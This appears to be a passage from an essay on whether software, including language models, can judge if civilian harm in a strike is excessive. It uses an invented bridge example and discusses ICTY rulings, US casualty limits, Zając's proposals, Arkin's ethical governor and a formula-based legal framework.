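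Planning software has changed the prospects for automated estimates of military advantage more at headquarters than on the weapon. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in planning operations and whole campaigns, starting with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Such a system could combine the plan, the supply network and the latest damage reports, and recalculate the value of the bridge whenever one of them changed. If it lacked information about the commander's intentions, the army could solve that by giving it access.

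Armies already record much of what the software would need to estimate military advantage. Vestner explains that targeting under American and NATO doctrine begins with the commander's objectives and intent, and ends by assessing whether the strikes had the desired effects. He also writes that using AI in targeting requires people to convert qualitative judgments into quantitative ones. This is true of a weapon with preset parameters but less true of a language model, which can read the commander's intent in ordinary prose and explain how the loss of a bridge might affect it.

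The enemy's response remains uncertain. Zając wrote that nobody can calculate the effect of a decision in war the way a chess engine evaluates a move, and that commanders can seldom even estimate how many lives an attack will save. Software can simulate thousands of responses to the loss of the bridge, but the results will be misleading if its data omit a floating bridge hidden in a wood. Human planners would have no advantage here, because they would miss the floating bridge too. The risk of such omissions is a reason to show the commander the range of outcomes, from 750 to 9,000 tonnes, and the assumptions behind it.

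An army could check some of the software's predictions after a strike by counting the trucks that got through and the days until traffic recovered. It would be much harder to check whether a 750-tonne supply shortfall had made an offensive succeed, because nobody would see the same offensive against a fully supplied enemy.

The value of the bridge depends on the plan, so software that helps write the plan can raise that value by proposing an offensive that relies on the bridge's destruction. Human planners can do the same. Dinstein would judge advantage by the attacking commander's own state of mind, which gives little protection against a bad plan. Zając prefers the standard of the reasonable commander, because an officer may plainly overvalue a useless position or an outdated weapon. Under that standard, someone would have to ask whether the offensive made military sense before accepting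 the software's estimate of the bridge's value.

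## Judging whether the harm is excessive

A night strike on the hypothetical bridge is expected to cause 8 deaths and to leave the defending force 750 tonnes short of supplies over the 5 days before a floating bridge opens. Even if every estimate is correct, someone still has to decide whether 8 deaths are excessive in relation to that shortage.

The usual argument against letting a machine decide whether harm is excessive is broadly right, but it implies less about machines than people often assume. The argument is that the decision is a value judgment, because civilian lives and tonnes of supplies have no common unit, and neither the law nor past cases fix a rate of exchange between them.

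### Lives, tonnes and the missing rate of exchange

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wrote that the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values". It added that one cannot easily weigh the value of innocent lives against capturing a particular military objective.

Even a common unit would not be enough to judge whether harm is excessive. Zając recounts the case of an American captain in Afghanistan who, under fire and with two wounded men, fired missiles at a building that he knew contained a mother and child. If the wounded would otherwise have died, there were two lives on each side. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would weigh a nation's own soldiers against enemy civilians at roughly one to one, which makes the captain's choice barely acceptable. By the same ratio, it would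 have been wrong to fire at a house with two mothers and four children inside. But the ratio is a moral position. Someone who thinks that soldiers should accept more risk than civilians would choose a different one, and we cannot tell which is right by counting lives.

Different kinds of harm are hard to compare even with each other, before anyone weighs them against the military advantage. Zając asks whether maiming five people is better than killing one. He thinks most people would find it insane to accept making seven families homeless to save a life but refuse to make eight homeless. A program with a fixed threshold draws this kind of line. Speed limits are also arbitrary at the boundary, so the objection isn't decisive, but a legislature chose the speed limit.

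In proportionality, "excessive" is a legal standard, like a duty to drive carefully, and leaves more to the person applying it than a rule such as a speed limit would. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Zając quotes, accepts that the proportionality provision allows "a fairly broad margin of judgment". The ICTY committee listed the questions that remain open even when everyone accepts the principle. These include how to value military advantage relative to civilian harm, what to count on each side, over what time and area to count it, and how much danger a commander must accept for the attacking forces to spare civilians.

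Scholars disagree even about what to do when a case is close. Gary Solis, an American scholar of the law of war, holds that close cases are not violations. Adil Haque, who criticised the strike on the B1 bridge, argues that as a matter of ethics soldiers should attack only if the attack is clearly proportionate. If 8 deaths for 750 tonnes is a close case, Solis's approach permits the strike and Haque's forbids it, even if they agree on every fact and on how close the case is. Software would need an instruction for close cases, and whoever wrote it would be choosing between these positions.

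The same figures can also lead to different verdicts. Eight expected deaths may be defensible if the attacker's offensive begins on day 3, when the defenders are running short of shells, but probably not in a lull with no operation planned. A commander could consistently approve the strike during the offensive and refuse it in the lull, even though the rate is about 94 tonnes per death (750 divided by 8) in both cases.

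This example doesn't isolate the value judgment, because the date of the offensive is a fact that software can take into account if it has the plan. One could say that the planners were measuring the wrong thing when they counted tonnes. A better test keeps the plan fixed as well. Suppose two commanders agree that the offensive starts on day 3, that the shortage will make the defenders ration shells for two days, and that about 8 civilians will die. If one approves the strike and the other refuses, neither has made a mistake about the facts, and nothing that happens afterwards could show which of them was right.

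### What the Yugoslavia tribunal decided

Precedent could have narrowed the gap if courts had ruled on, say, fifty attacks and recorded the expected deaths, the military gain and the verdict for each. A planner could then at least see how the bridge compared with those targets. The tribunal in The Hague dealt with attacks on bridges at least twice, but neither occasion produced anything like such a record.

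In the ICTY committee's two easy examples, an army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing a field nearby. For cases in between, the committee relied on the judgment of a reasonable military commander. It thought such commanders would often agree that harm was clearly disproportionate, but that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian injury against military advantage differently.

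The committee then reviewed a campaign of 10,484 strike sorties that killed about 500 civilians. At the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, NATO bombs aimed at a railway bridge, reportedly on a supply route to Serb forces in Kosovo, hit a passenger train and killed at least ten people. The committee counted this among the five most problematic incidents but concluded that none of them required an investigation. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, decided not to investigate any part of the campaign, according to ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000). The committee's discussion of proportionality gives no ratio of deaths to military gain that a planner could use.

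The committee also considered a suggestion made in January 2000 by the judges in another case, Kupreškić, that repeated attacks in the grey area between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful might together break the law. It answered that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them, and took the judges to mean an overall assessment of civilian victims against the goals of the campaign. Automation makes this question more pressing because a program with a lenient setting would approve all of twenty close cases, whereas twenty commanders would probably approve some and refuse others.

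In the Mostar case, judges weighed the military advantage of destroying a bridge against the harm to civilians. Tribess reproduces the main passages in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al*, for the ICRC's casebook. On 8 November 1993 a tank of the HVO, the Bosnian Croat force, fired at the Old Bridge all day, and the bridge collapsed the next morning. The trial judges found that the Bosnian government's army had depended on the bridge to move troops, food and equipment, and that its loss made resupply practically impossible, so it was a military target. But its loss also isolated the Muslim enclave on the right bank almost completely, and a majority held that the harm to Muslim civilians was disproportionate.

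That conclusion takes up one sentence. *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?*, a commentary on the website JusticeInfo, criticizes the judgment for spending 80 paragraphs on the bridge without explaining how the judges weighed the harm against the advantage. The criticism is fair, because the judges could have said which harms mattered most, or whether another open crossing would have changed their minds. But they could not have derived the verdict from the findings alone, however much they explained. The presiding judge, Jean-Claude Antonetti, dissented on the ground that there is "no such thing as proportionate destruction", so a bridge that was a military objective had to be destroyed. He seems to have misunderstood the rule, which is about whether the harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, not about how much of the bridge is destroyed.

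The appeal judges did not repeat the comparison. According to the appeal judgment (ICTY, 2017), the relevant charge was wanton destruction of property without military necessity, which differs from launching a disproportionate attack. The majority reasoned that because the bridge was a military target, destroying it offered a definite military advantage and could not by itself be wanton destruction. Damage to other property might have met the definition, but the trial judges had found none. They had relied on isolation and psychological impact, neither of which is destruction of property, so an element of the crime was missing.

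The trial judges found that the HVO had committed wanton destruction but entered no convictions for it, so the appeal judges had none to overturn, and they declined to add any for the bridge. The convictions that rested partly on the bridge's destruction were for persecution and for terrorising civilians. The majority held that, given the bridge's military value, no reasonable court could have been sure that the HVO destroyed it with intent to discriminate against Muslims. It also criticised the trial judges for not mentioning that value when they found that the main aim was terror.

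Judge Fausto Pocar dissented, arguing that a disproportionate attack is unlawful in itself, so military necessity cannot justify it. He also argued that the majority appeared to leave the finding of disproportion standing while ignoring its consequences. He seems right about the general law. If being a military objective were enough to justify an attack, the proportionality rule would have no effect. A dataset that recorded the appeal as a ruling that the attack was proportionate would be wrong, and one that recorded the trial verdict would still not show how much weight the judges gave to civilian harm and military advantage.

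A longer list of judgments might not solve the problem either. Nasu argues in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that two ways of applying this law are diverging. Armed forces use it beforehand to guide decisions, while courts and other reviewers use it afterwards to assign responsibility. A criminal court acquits if it has a reasonable doubt, so an acquittal can mean only that prosecutors failed to prove their case. Software trained on acquittals may therefore be far more permissive than a careful commander.

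### Whether a machine can make the comparison at all

People who say that proportionality is a matter for human judgment may mean that no computation can make the comparison, that a computation can make it only with weights that people supply, or that a machine could match human verdicts but a person must still make the decision and answer for it. People often shift between these claims, although the evidence for each is different.

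A computation can make some of these judgments, because not all of them need a rate of exchange between civilian harm and military advantage. People often compare things that have no common unit. The examples of the refugee camp and the ammunition dump need no such rate, and neither do cases where one attack is worse than another on harm or advantage and no better on the other measure. Suppose a commander has decided that, with the offensive due on day 3, 8 expected civilian deaths are acceptable for a 750-tonne shortfall but 20 would be excessive. If nothing else changes, several other verdicts follow.

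| Expected deaths | Shortfall (tonnes) | What follows from the commander's two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | Acceptable |
| 8 | 9,000 | Acceptable |
| 33 | 750 | Excessive |
| 12 | 750 | Nothing |
| 20 | 9,000 | Nothing |

A simple program could fill in this table, and it could also flag the inconsistency if a tired staff approved 33 deaths in the morning after rejecting 20 the night before. But it could not settle a case with 12 deaths, or one where an attack does more harm and brings more advantage. The choice between night and morning can raise the same problem, because waiting until night spares 13 people but lets 150 tonnes across. If those tonnes make no difference to the battle, night is better, but if they do, someone has to weigh them against the 13 lives.

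How much this helps depends on how many real cases are clear, which nobody seems to know. Zając observes that writers on proportionality usually use extreme examples, which lie at the edges of a large grey area where plausible answers can differ by a factor of ten or more. If reasonable people put the limit for the invented bridge anywhere between 3 deaths and 30, a program could safely reject an attack that would kill 300 but would give little help with one that would kill 8. Bridges that serve both an army and a hospital probably fall in the grey area more often than most targets, because their loss matters so much to both.

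### Moral judgment without a written formula

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that two "compelling objections" support the widespread moral aversion to autonomous weapons. One, known as the anti-codifiability objection, holds that an autonomous weapon would have to replicate human moral judgment to be legitimate. On this view, robots cannot do so because they work from exhaustive lists of principles, and nobody can reduce moral judgment to such a list. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) states the assumption that people program robots with step-by-step instructions.

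The premise about morality is plausible. A programmer might begin with a rule against cutting a town off from its only hospital. The rule would need an exception for a bridge that tanks will cross in an hour to shell the town, and that exception would need its own exception if the attacker could stop the tanks on the road beyond. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that it was complete.

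The premise about robots no longer holds in general. Engineers write a neural network's training procedure, but not the criteria the network ends up using. A network can recognise faces although nobody has written an adequate definition of a face, and it could in principle learn from examples to reproduce verdicts about proportionality. Defenders of the objection could reply that a trained network is still a list of numbers and operations, and therefore still a code. But in that case, a network that matched human verdicts would show that moral judgment can be codified, though not in principles a person could read. Either way, the lack of a written formula doesn't prevent a machine from making the comparison. Human officers also learn from cases and corrections without a complete formula.

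The remaining part of the objection is that the model's judgments are hard to check. People can't inspect principles they can't write down, and a model that matches its trainers' judgments on a thousand bridges may get the next one wrong. Schieman, writing in the philosophy journal *Existenz*, imagines a machine trained on examples of lawful actions but with no explicit representation of the law. It would learn something closely resembling the rule that targeting civilians is always illegal, but not the rule itself, and Schieman sees a vast moral difference between the two.

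This worry is serious for the ban on targeting civilians, which has no exceptions, but less damaging for proportionality, which was never a categorical rule. Unlike the machine in the example, a language model can work with the text of the Protocol as well as with past cases, and developers can add fixed prohibitions that training cannot erode. These measures don't remove every difficulty of following abstract rules. Schieman also lists differences between kinds of rules, variation in meaning, and the demands of global reasoning. Variation in meaning is an acute problem for a word like "excessive".

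Some legal scholars object that a learned model treats each attack only as an instance of patterns in its training data and never considers it individually. This describes a classifier with a fixed set of inputs quite well, but it is less true of a language model that can read the file on a particular bridge, including the date of the offensive and the state of the hospital. Zając argued in 2023 that no software can judge whether harm is excessive without a human level of general understanding, because such judgments require detailed knowledge of the social and ethical context. Current models have much more of that knowledge than the systems available then, and experiments can test how closely their judgments match those of experts.

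A better reason for caution is the lack of cases with known correct answers. Zając doubts that military lawyers and ethicists could supply a good enough database of properly solved cases. A developer can check a face recognition model against who was in the photograph, but can check a judgment about 8 deaths against 750 tonnes only against what certain people said. Even a perfect match with their verdicts would show only that the model has learned to agree with them.

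### Where the weights come from

The claim that people must supply the weights is therefore the most defensible of the three. It is easiest to see with an explicit formula:

largest acceptable number of deaths = shortfall ÷ tonnes required to justify one death

| Tonnes required to justify one death | Deaths accepted for 750 tonnes | Verdict on 8 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | Not excessive |
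| 100 | 7.5 | Excessive, narrowly |
| 200 | 3.75 | Excessive |

No fact about the river, the traffic or the hospital determines which row to use. The formula is crude because it ignores the plan, but a more sophisticated one would have more weights for someone to set. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), for example, simulates a person and an AI agent jointly assessing an operation against air defences that could cut off civilians' fibre connections. The simulation runs smoothly because its designers fixed the starting values and made military advantage depend partly on authority. It shows that software can make the comparison once people have made such choices, but not that the choices are right.

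In a learned model, the relative weight given to civilian harm and military advantage is harder to see, but it still comes from people, because developers choose whose verdicts to train on. Zając reports that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of moves they favour and to value their own troops above civilians, especially enemy civilians. A model trained on commanders' approvals would probably reproduce both tendencies, while one trained on human rights lawyers' verdicts would reproduce different ones. Averaging the two groups' verdicts doesn't produce a neutral answer, because someone has to decide how many of each to include.

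A developer might avoid the issue by training or testing a model only on the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well language models follow military rules, includes a question about a target whose destruction will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can get full marks without any view on whether 15 casualties would be excessive. The question doesn't contain enough information to decide that. Even if it did, an official answer would commit its writers to a position on how much harm is too much.

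A general-purpose model will often give a verdict anyway if asked. How it weighs civilian harm against military advantage then depends on the human writing it was trained on and on what its developer rewarded during training. Perhaps nobody decided that this weighting was right for decisions about bombing bridges. An army that relied on such a verdict would be using a moral standard that none of its commanders had adopted, and models from different companies might apply different standards to the same attack.

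If some answers about excessive harm are objectively correct, a machine might find them more reliably than people do, just as it might find a better mathematical proof. But even people who believe correct answers exist would have to decide whether to trust the machine's, because they couldn't check them line by line as they could a proof. There is no agreed procedure for checking that 8 deaths are acceptable and 9 are not.

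### Why a person might have to decide anyway

If people can supply the weights and a machine can apply them well, the remaining question is whether it should. The ICRC holds that the law requires humans to make certain evaluations themselves, however well a machine could make them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which covers decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, argues on more practical grounds that the law's qualitative assessments depend on someone having the training, information, time and procedures to make them. Software can undermine these conditions even when a person formally decides, because people defer to its output and cannot see how it produced that output.

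If the screen showed only the word "proportionate", the commander in the invented bridge example could not tell whether the software had counted the 6 indirect deaths or had assumed an offensive that headquarters cancelled the day before. Human Rights Watch says such a decision-maker is applying the law to a representation of the situation that they cannot test. It cites reports that Israeli officers spent around 20 seconds reviewing each person the Lavender system proposed as a target. It calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards.

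Much of this criticism is about hiding the reasoning and rushing the reviewer. A program that displayed the separate estimates without giving a verdict would avoid some of it. Other objections would apply even to a fast, accurate and transparent machine. One is that only a being that can die understands what it is deciding when it accepts eight deaths. Another is the remaining objection in Purves and colleagues, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing.

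Many people feel strongly that these arguments are right, but they are hard to turn into a legal requirement. A commander's good reasons do not make the patients on the detour any safer, and courts do not usually examine motives. When prosecutors in the Mostar case argued that the HVO had destroyed the bridge as retribution, the appeal judges replied that motive was legally irrelevant, according to the ICTY. A commander who reached a lawful decision without feeling how serious it was has not broken the proportionality rule.

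Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, rejects the moral argument's premise that autonomous weapons make decisions. He thinks this misuses the word "decision." Zając agrees that the decisions belong to programmers and commanders, and would ask whether people can make proportionality judgments for a weapon ahead of time. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply that machines still deserve scrutiny because they transform what human decision-makers do. They also argue that the law assumes human capacities and limitations, and that this view doesn't require great faith in human goodness.

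Each side is right about some strikes. If a commander has already weighed the expected deaths against the military value of destroying a particular bridge, the drone sent there makes no comparison. But if a patrolling drone strikes a bridge that nobody has assessed, the commander has approved only a general policy, and the software has determined what that policy implies for a particular town.

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller also presses his critics to say whether they reject any comparison of human and machine performance or only expect the machine to do worse. He notes that the legal scholar Marta Bo finds the comparison conceptually problematic, while Schwarz and Renic seem to waver. If trials showed that relying on a machine's judgments spared more civilians for the same military results, anyone who objected only to the quality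 of those judgments should change their mind. Anyone who thinks a human must decide could still hold that view, but should admit that the requirement might lead to more civilian deaths.

*Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) goes much further than Heller and argues that the values of the rule of law require machines to administer it, which by implication includes the law of war. Consistency is an obvious attraction. Zając quotes the legal scholar Judith Gardam's remark that the lack of precision in this area "operates in the interest of the military rather than that of civilians". A fixed and public set of weights might protect people near a bridge better than the discretion of an officer who is eager to destroy it.

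However, the analogy with the rule of law is weak in one respect. A domestic judge is independent of the parties, whereas in war the attacker would own the machine, choose its weights, and probably keep them classified. The machine would apply those weights consistently, but the people under attack would have had no say in them.

The remaining argument is that someone must answer for the decision, and it applies even if machines make the comparison well. Bellaby, in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, but that their complexity makes them appear to decide for themselves and creates an illusion that their operators are shielded from responsibility. A court cannot usefully cross-examine or punish a drone. If the operator, the commander and the developer can each blame the software, no one may be held accountable for the eight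 deaths.

This argument requires someone with authority over the attack to adopt the verdict and be able to defend it. Software can do the arithmetic, and the argument doesn't obviously rule out software proposing the verdict. A commander could say, "I accepted 8 expected deaths because our offensive began on day 3, and in a lull I would have refused." An investigator could challenge both claims. If the commander can say only that the system rated the strike as proportionate, the investigator would have to ask who chose the weights, and possibly no one did.

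## Limits, price lists and formal models set before the attack

If named people set the weights before an attack and the software only applies them, an investigator at least knows whom to question about them. Armies and researchers have tried or proposed several such designs, which differ mainly in how much of the military situation the people setting the weights can consider.

### A maximum number of deaths

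The simplest design is a casualty limit. A senior official sets a number, planners estimate the civilian harm from a strike, and the rule compares the two.

The American limits grew out of a missed attack on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, according to Defense Daily. Peter Gersten, then an air force major in charge of a Predator drone cell, recalls that his team had identified the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car. A lawyer at Central Command, the regional headquarters, stopped the attack because four people near Omar might have been civilians, and the team lost him. Some months later the command held a conference to agree on civilian limits in advance, which by Gersten's account were at first a way to end such arguments. If the limit was six and four civilians were present, a commander could fire and the lawyer would have nothing left to dispute.

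The limit was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden, when it was typically zero for a low-level commander. So the limits included a rough judgment of military advantage, made once for each kind of target.

Formally, the limit determined only who decided whether to attack. Adams (2017) describes it as the largest number of possible civilian casualties that a decision maker could approve. Under the instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015), the Secretary of Defense or the president decided on targets above the limit, unless they had delegated the decision.

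In practice, referral could involve little scrutiny. During the war against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He told Defense Daily that Austin answered "do what you see best" every time. Some limits also reportedly worked as standing permission. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites an Israeli operator who said that, without special permission, forces could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike killed 20 civilians. Dorsey argues that a fixed benchmark encourages commanders to rubber-stamp a calculation when the law requires a fresh assessment of each case. Commanders may also anchor on the number and adjust their judgment too little when new information arrives.

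The Pentagon stopped using the limits in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful, a spokesman told Defense Daily. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed, citing strong evidence that lower limits meant fewer civilian deaths. David Deptula, a retired general, said that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Woods and Deptula could both be right, since limits that reduce deaths from strikes may also prolong a war.

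The replacement sets no numerical limit. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting chief, describes it as a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking and investigation. The Pentagon made this a department-wide plan in August 2022, and Garlasco told The Intercept (2022) that it was the first such standard in US military history. The Stimson Center (2024) reported that by October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of 166 new posts and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Five months later Finkelstein (2025), in *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm*, wrote that officials had marked both the plan and the centre for elimination. Investigators and trained staff may well protect civilians better than a limit did, but they don't provide a threshold that a programmer could enter into a targeting system.

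### A limit of ten at the invented bridge

Suppose that the attacker in the worked example sets a limit of 10 expected deaths and has software refuse anything above it.

| Strike | Added risk per transfer | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1% | 8 | Passes |
| Morning | 1% | 21 | Refused |
| Night | 3% | 20 | Refused |

The results are the same whether the attacker's offensive starts on day 3 or nobody has planned one. In a lull, the night strike would still pass, even though it would kill 8 people for almost no military gain. Staff could lower the limit during lulls, but then they would be judging the military advantage themselves and using the number to record their conclusion.

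Whether the night strike passes also depends on a medical guess. With 600 transfers, the total reaches 10 when the added risk is about 1.3 percentage points, and no planner could distinguish 1.2 points from 1.4. Under the 2015 American method, which leaves out indirect deaths, the night strike would pass at any transfer risk.

The limit applies to each strike separately, so it doesn't cap expected deaths across a campaign. Night strikes on twenty similar bridges would all fall within the limit, with 160 expected deaths in total.

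A limit also works only if the estimate of civilian harm is accurate. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentifying the target. This error can leave the estimate well below any limit.

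### Empty areas and judgments made in advance

Zając proposes three ways for people to make proportionality judgments for an autonomous weapon ahead of time. The most cautious is to use the weapon only where it will cause no more than negligible civilian harm. The commander specifies an area and a period, and the weapon must not carry out any attack there that would endanger civilians. Zając expects this approach to cover most naval combat and almost all air combat, as well as combat in deserts, polar regions and fortified zones. Commanders could also expose machines to risks they would not ask soldiers to take, such as letting the enemy shoot first.

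Few bridges would qualify, because they are mostly where people travel. The test is also easy to misapply. At three in the morning there may be nobody on or near the invented bridge, in which case a drone ordered to avoid visible civilians would attack, and the 6 expected deaths among ambulance patients would still follow. For a bridge, the area has to be free of everyone who depends on the crossing, including people far outside the drone's view.

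Zając also proposes that a commander decide before launch how many civilian deaths would be excessive for one specific target. When the drone arrives, it estimates the civilian deaths and attacks unless the estimate exceeds that number. Zając sees no morally relevant difference between this and giving a pilot the same instruction. The drone may even apply the limit more reliably, because a pilot who wants the attack to go ahead might lower the estimate.

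How long each judgment stays valid would depend on the target. Zając thinks a rail link will be just as important a day later, while a building that anchors the enemy's defences may lose its value within an hour.

Of the three proposals, this is the most promising for strikes on a bridge, because the commander can know about the offensive and set the number accordingly. But even for transport, a judgment can go out of date in less than a day. As Israel destroyed one Litani crossing after another, each strike changed the value of the remaining bridges to both sides. The judgment should therefore also expire after events such as the opening of a floating bridge or the postponement of the offensive.

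The drone also has to account for deaths it cannot detect. Zając proposes that staff load a database of essential infrastructure with restrictions on attacking it or, more strictly, that the software treat any damage to such infrastructure as disproportionate. The stricter version would rule out attacking the invented bridge. A commander who still wanted to attack could subtract the expected deaths among patients before launch. If the total limit were 10 deaths and 6 patients were expected to die, the drone would get a limit of 4 deaths among people on the bridge. It would then attack at night, when it estimates 2 deaths there, and not attack in the morning, when it estimates 15.

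### A price list for tanks and bridges

Zając's most disputed proposal is to attach "price tags" to types of military hardware. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths destroying a tank could justify in one sector of the front. A drone searching that sector would recognise a tank, estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and attack if the estimate was within that limit.

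The price reflects only the minimum value of destroying any tank. A drone cannot detect that a particular tank is about to break through the line, so it counts that extra value as zero and does not attack in cases where a person might. Zając admits that destroying an abandoned tank, or one whose crew is about to surrender, may bring no advantage. Commanders would have to consider how often the drone makes such mistakes.

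The legal scholar Markus Wagner objects that nobody can determine beforehand the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment. Zając replies that people can often judge this several hours ahead, and that otherwise armed forces could not use artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. The comparison is weak, since a shell usually lands within minutes.

Louise Doswald-Beck, co-author of the ICRC's study of customary law, has said that nobody can state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając agrees that exact numbers are impossible, but he thinks reasonable people would accept that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually is not. That seems right, though the commander must still decide how many civilian deaths to accept between 1 and 100.

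Price lists work much less well for bridges than for tanks. Destroying a tank deprives the enemy of it wherever it stands, but destroying a bridge mainly removes a way across, which may be worth nothing if another road can carry the traffic. The minimum value of a bridge is therefore about zero, so on Zając's cautious principle the list should allow no deaths for destroying one. Basing the number on a bridge's average value would be worse, because it would allow deaths for useless bridges and forbid some attacks on vital ones.

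The values of bridges can't simply be added together either. Ten destroyed tanks are worth very roughly ten times as much as one. But in the worked example, destroying both routes causes a larger shortage than the sum of the shortages from destroying each route alone. A price list that gives each crossing a separate value cannot represent this extra shortage.

A commander could make the price depend on conditions:

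| Situation this week | Deaths accepted for the bridge |
|---|---|
| Offensive due within 5 days, other route limited to 250 tonnes | 10 |
| Offensive due within 5 days, other route can carry 400 tonnes | 0 |
| No offensive planned | 0 |

This list might work for a week if someone checks each morning which row applies. However, it covers only one bridge. The next bridge would need different rows, so the staff would again have to judge each target in advance.

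The drone could instead attack the supply trucks. Zając mentions them as something a commander might assign a value to, and like tanks they have some minimum value when they belong to the army. Hitting them on the open road would also leave the bridge standing for ambulances. But military supply trucks are hard to recognize because they can look just like civilian ones.

### The ethical governor

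In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an "ethical governor" in a simulation, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sat between a drone's controller and its weapons, and checked every attack the controller proposed.

The governor first turned sensor data into statements, such as that the target was near a cultural landmark. It compared these with prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and a single violation blocked the attack. If there was none, at least one rule of engagement had to require the attack. The governor then searched through the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least damage. Finally, it checked that damage against a table,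 whose values the team had made up for the demonstration:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy was between a hospital and a crowded apartment building. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings, though the bomb might kill people in a nearby taxi.

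The hospital was safe in the simulation because the software identified it as within reach of the bomb's blast. In the invented bridge case, the hospital could be many kilometres away, and the governor would not count the patients who could no longer get there in time after the strike. The governor also left the military advantage entirely to people, who had to enter the necessity level before the mission. Zając points out that tables like this move the vagueness of "excessive" into their labels. If the bridge has a necessity of 2, the result depends on whether 8 deaths count as "low" or "medium".

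*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", that dealt partly with operators who wanted to override the system. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for later review, which might discourage illegal attacks. Arkin had received little or no feedback from the Defense Department and did not know whether it would use the design.

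### Proportionality as a formula

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, go further and write the legal tests as formulas. They presented the framework in 2022 at COINE, a workshop on norms and ethics in systems of software agents. It is a position paper, and they had not built the system. It would work as follows:

1. From intelligence about the situation, the system lists the possible decisions. Each is a combination of target, weapon and method of attack.
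2. It predicts the possible results of each decision and how likely they are.
3. It gives each result a score for military advantage (MA) and another for incidental harm (IH). People first score a set of example results, and a statistical model learns from them how to score new ones.
4. It multiplies the scores by the probabilities to get an expected MA and IH for each decision.
5. It discards decisions that would breach a treaty, miss the commander's goals or fail any of three legal tests.
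6. It ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage.

The proportionality test is:

a decision is lawful if IH ÷ MA ≤ p

where p is the most harm that the law accepts for each unit of advantage. Another test covers the duty to minimise harm, and selects the decision with the lowest IH ÷ MA. The last applies Article 57(3) of the Protocol, which concerns a choice between targets. If two decisions offer about the same MA, it selects the one with less IH.

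Kwik and colleagues would allow opaque machine learning for prediction and scoring but keep the legal tests explicit, so that a reviewer could see which test a strike had failed. This is an advantage over a model that produces only a verdict.

Suppose IH is the number of expected deaths and p is 0.1. The people who score the examples give a 750-tonne shortage 100 points just before an offensive and 10 points in a lull. They give a 9,000-tonne shortage 1,000 points before an offensive.

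| Strike | IH | MA | IH ÷ MA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, before the offensive | 8 | 100 | 0.08 | Lawful |
| Morning, before the offensive | 21 | 100 | 0.21 | Unlawful |
| Night, in a lull | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | Unlawful |
| Morning, before the offensive, with a 20% chance that no floating bridge opens | 21 | 280 | 0.075 | Lawful |

Unlike the fixed limit, the formula gives different results for the offensive and the lull. Its weakness shows in the last row, where the 280 points are 80 per cent of 100 plus 20 per cent of 1,000. The morning strike is lawful under the formula only because of a one-in-five chance of a much longer shortage, which may be too speculative to count.

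Kwik and colleagues don't say what p should be. To tell how permissive the system was, a reviewer would need to see the scored examples as well as p, because doubling every score for military advantage would have the same effect as doubling p. For bridges, these scores would also go out of date whenever the attacker's plan changed.

The minimisation test selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is not always the one with the least harm. It would select a strike that kills 30 people over one that kills 8 if the first brought four times the advantage. Read literally, the test also permits at most one option. If that option relied on a banned weapon, the system would reject every option, including lawful ones. Developers could fix both faults by applying the treaty test first and then comparing harm only among options with similar advantages.

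### Software that can only refuse

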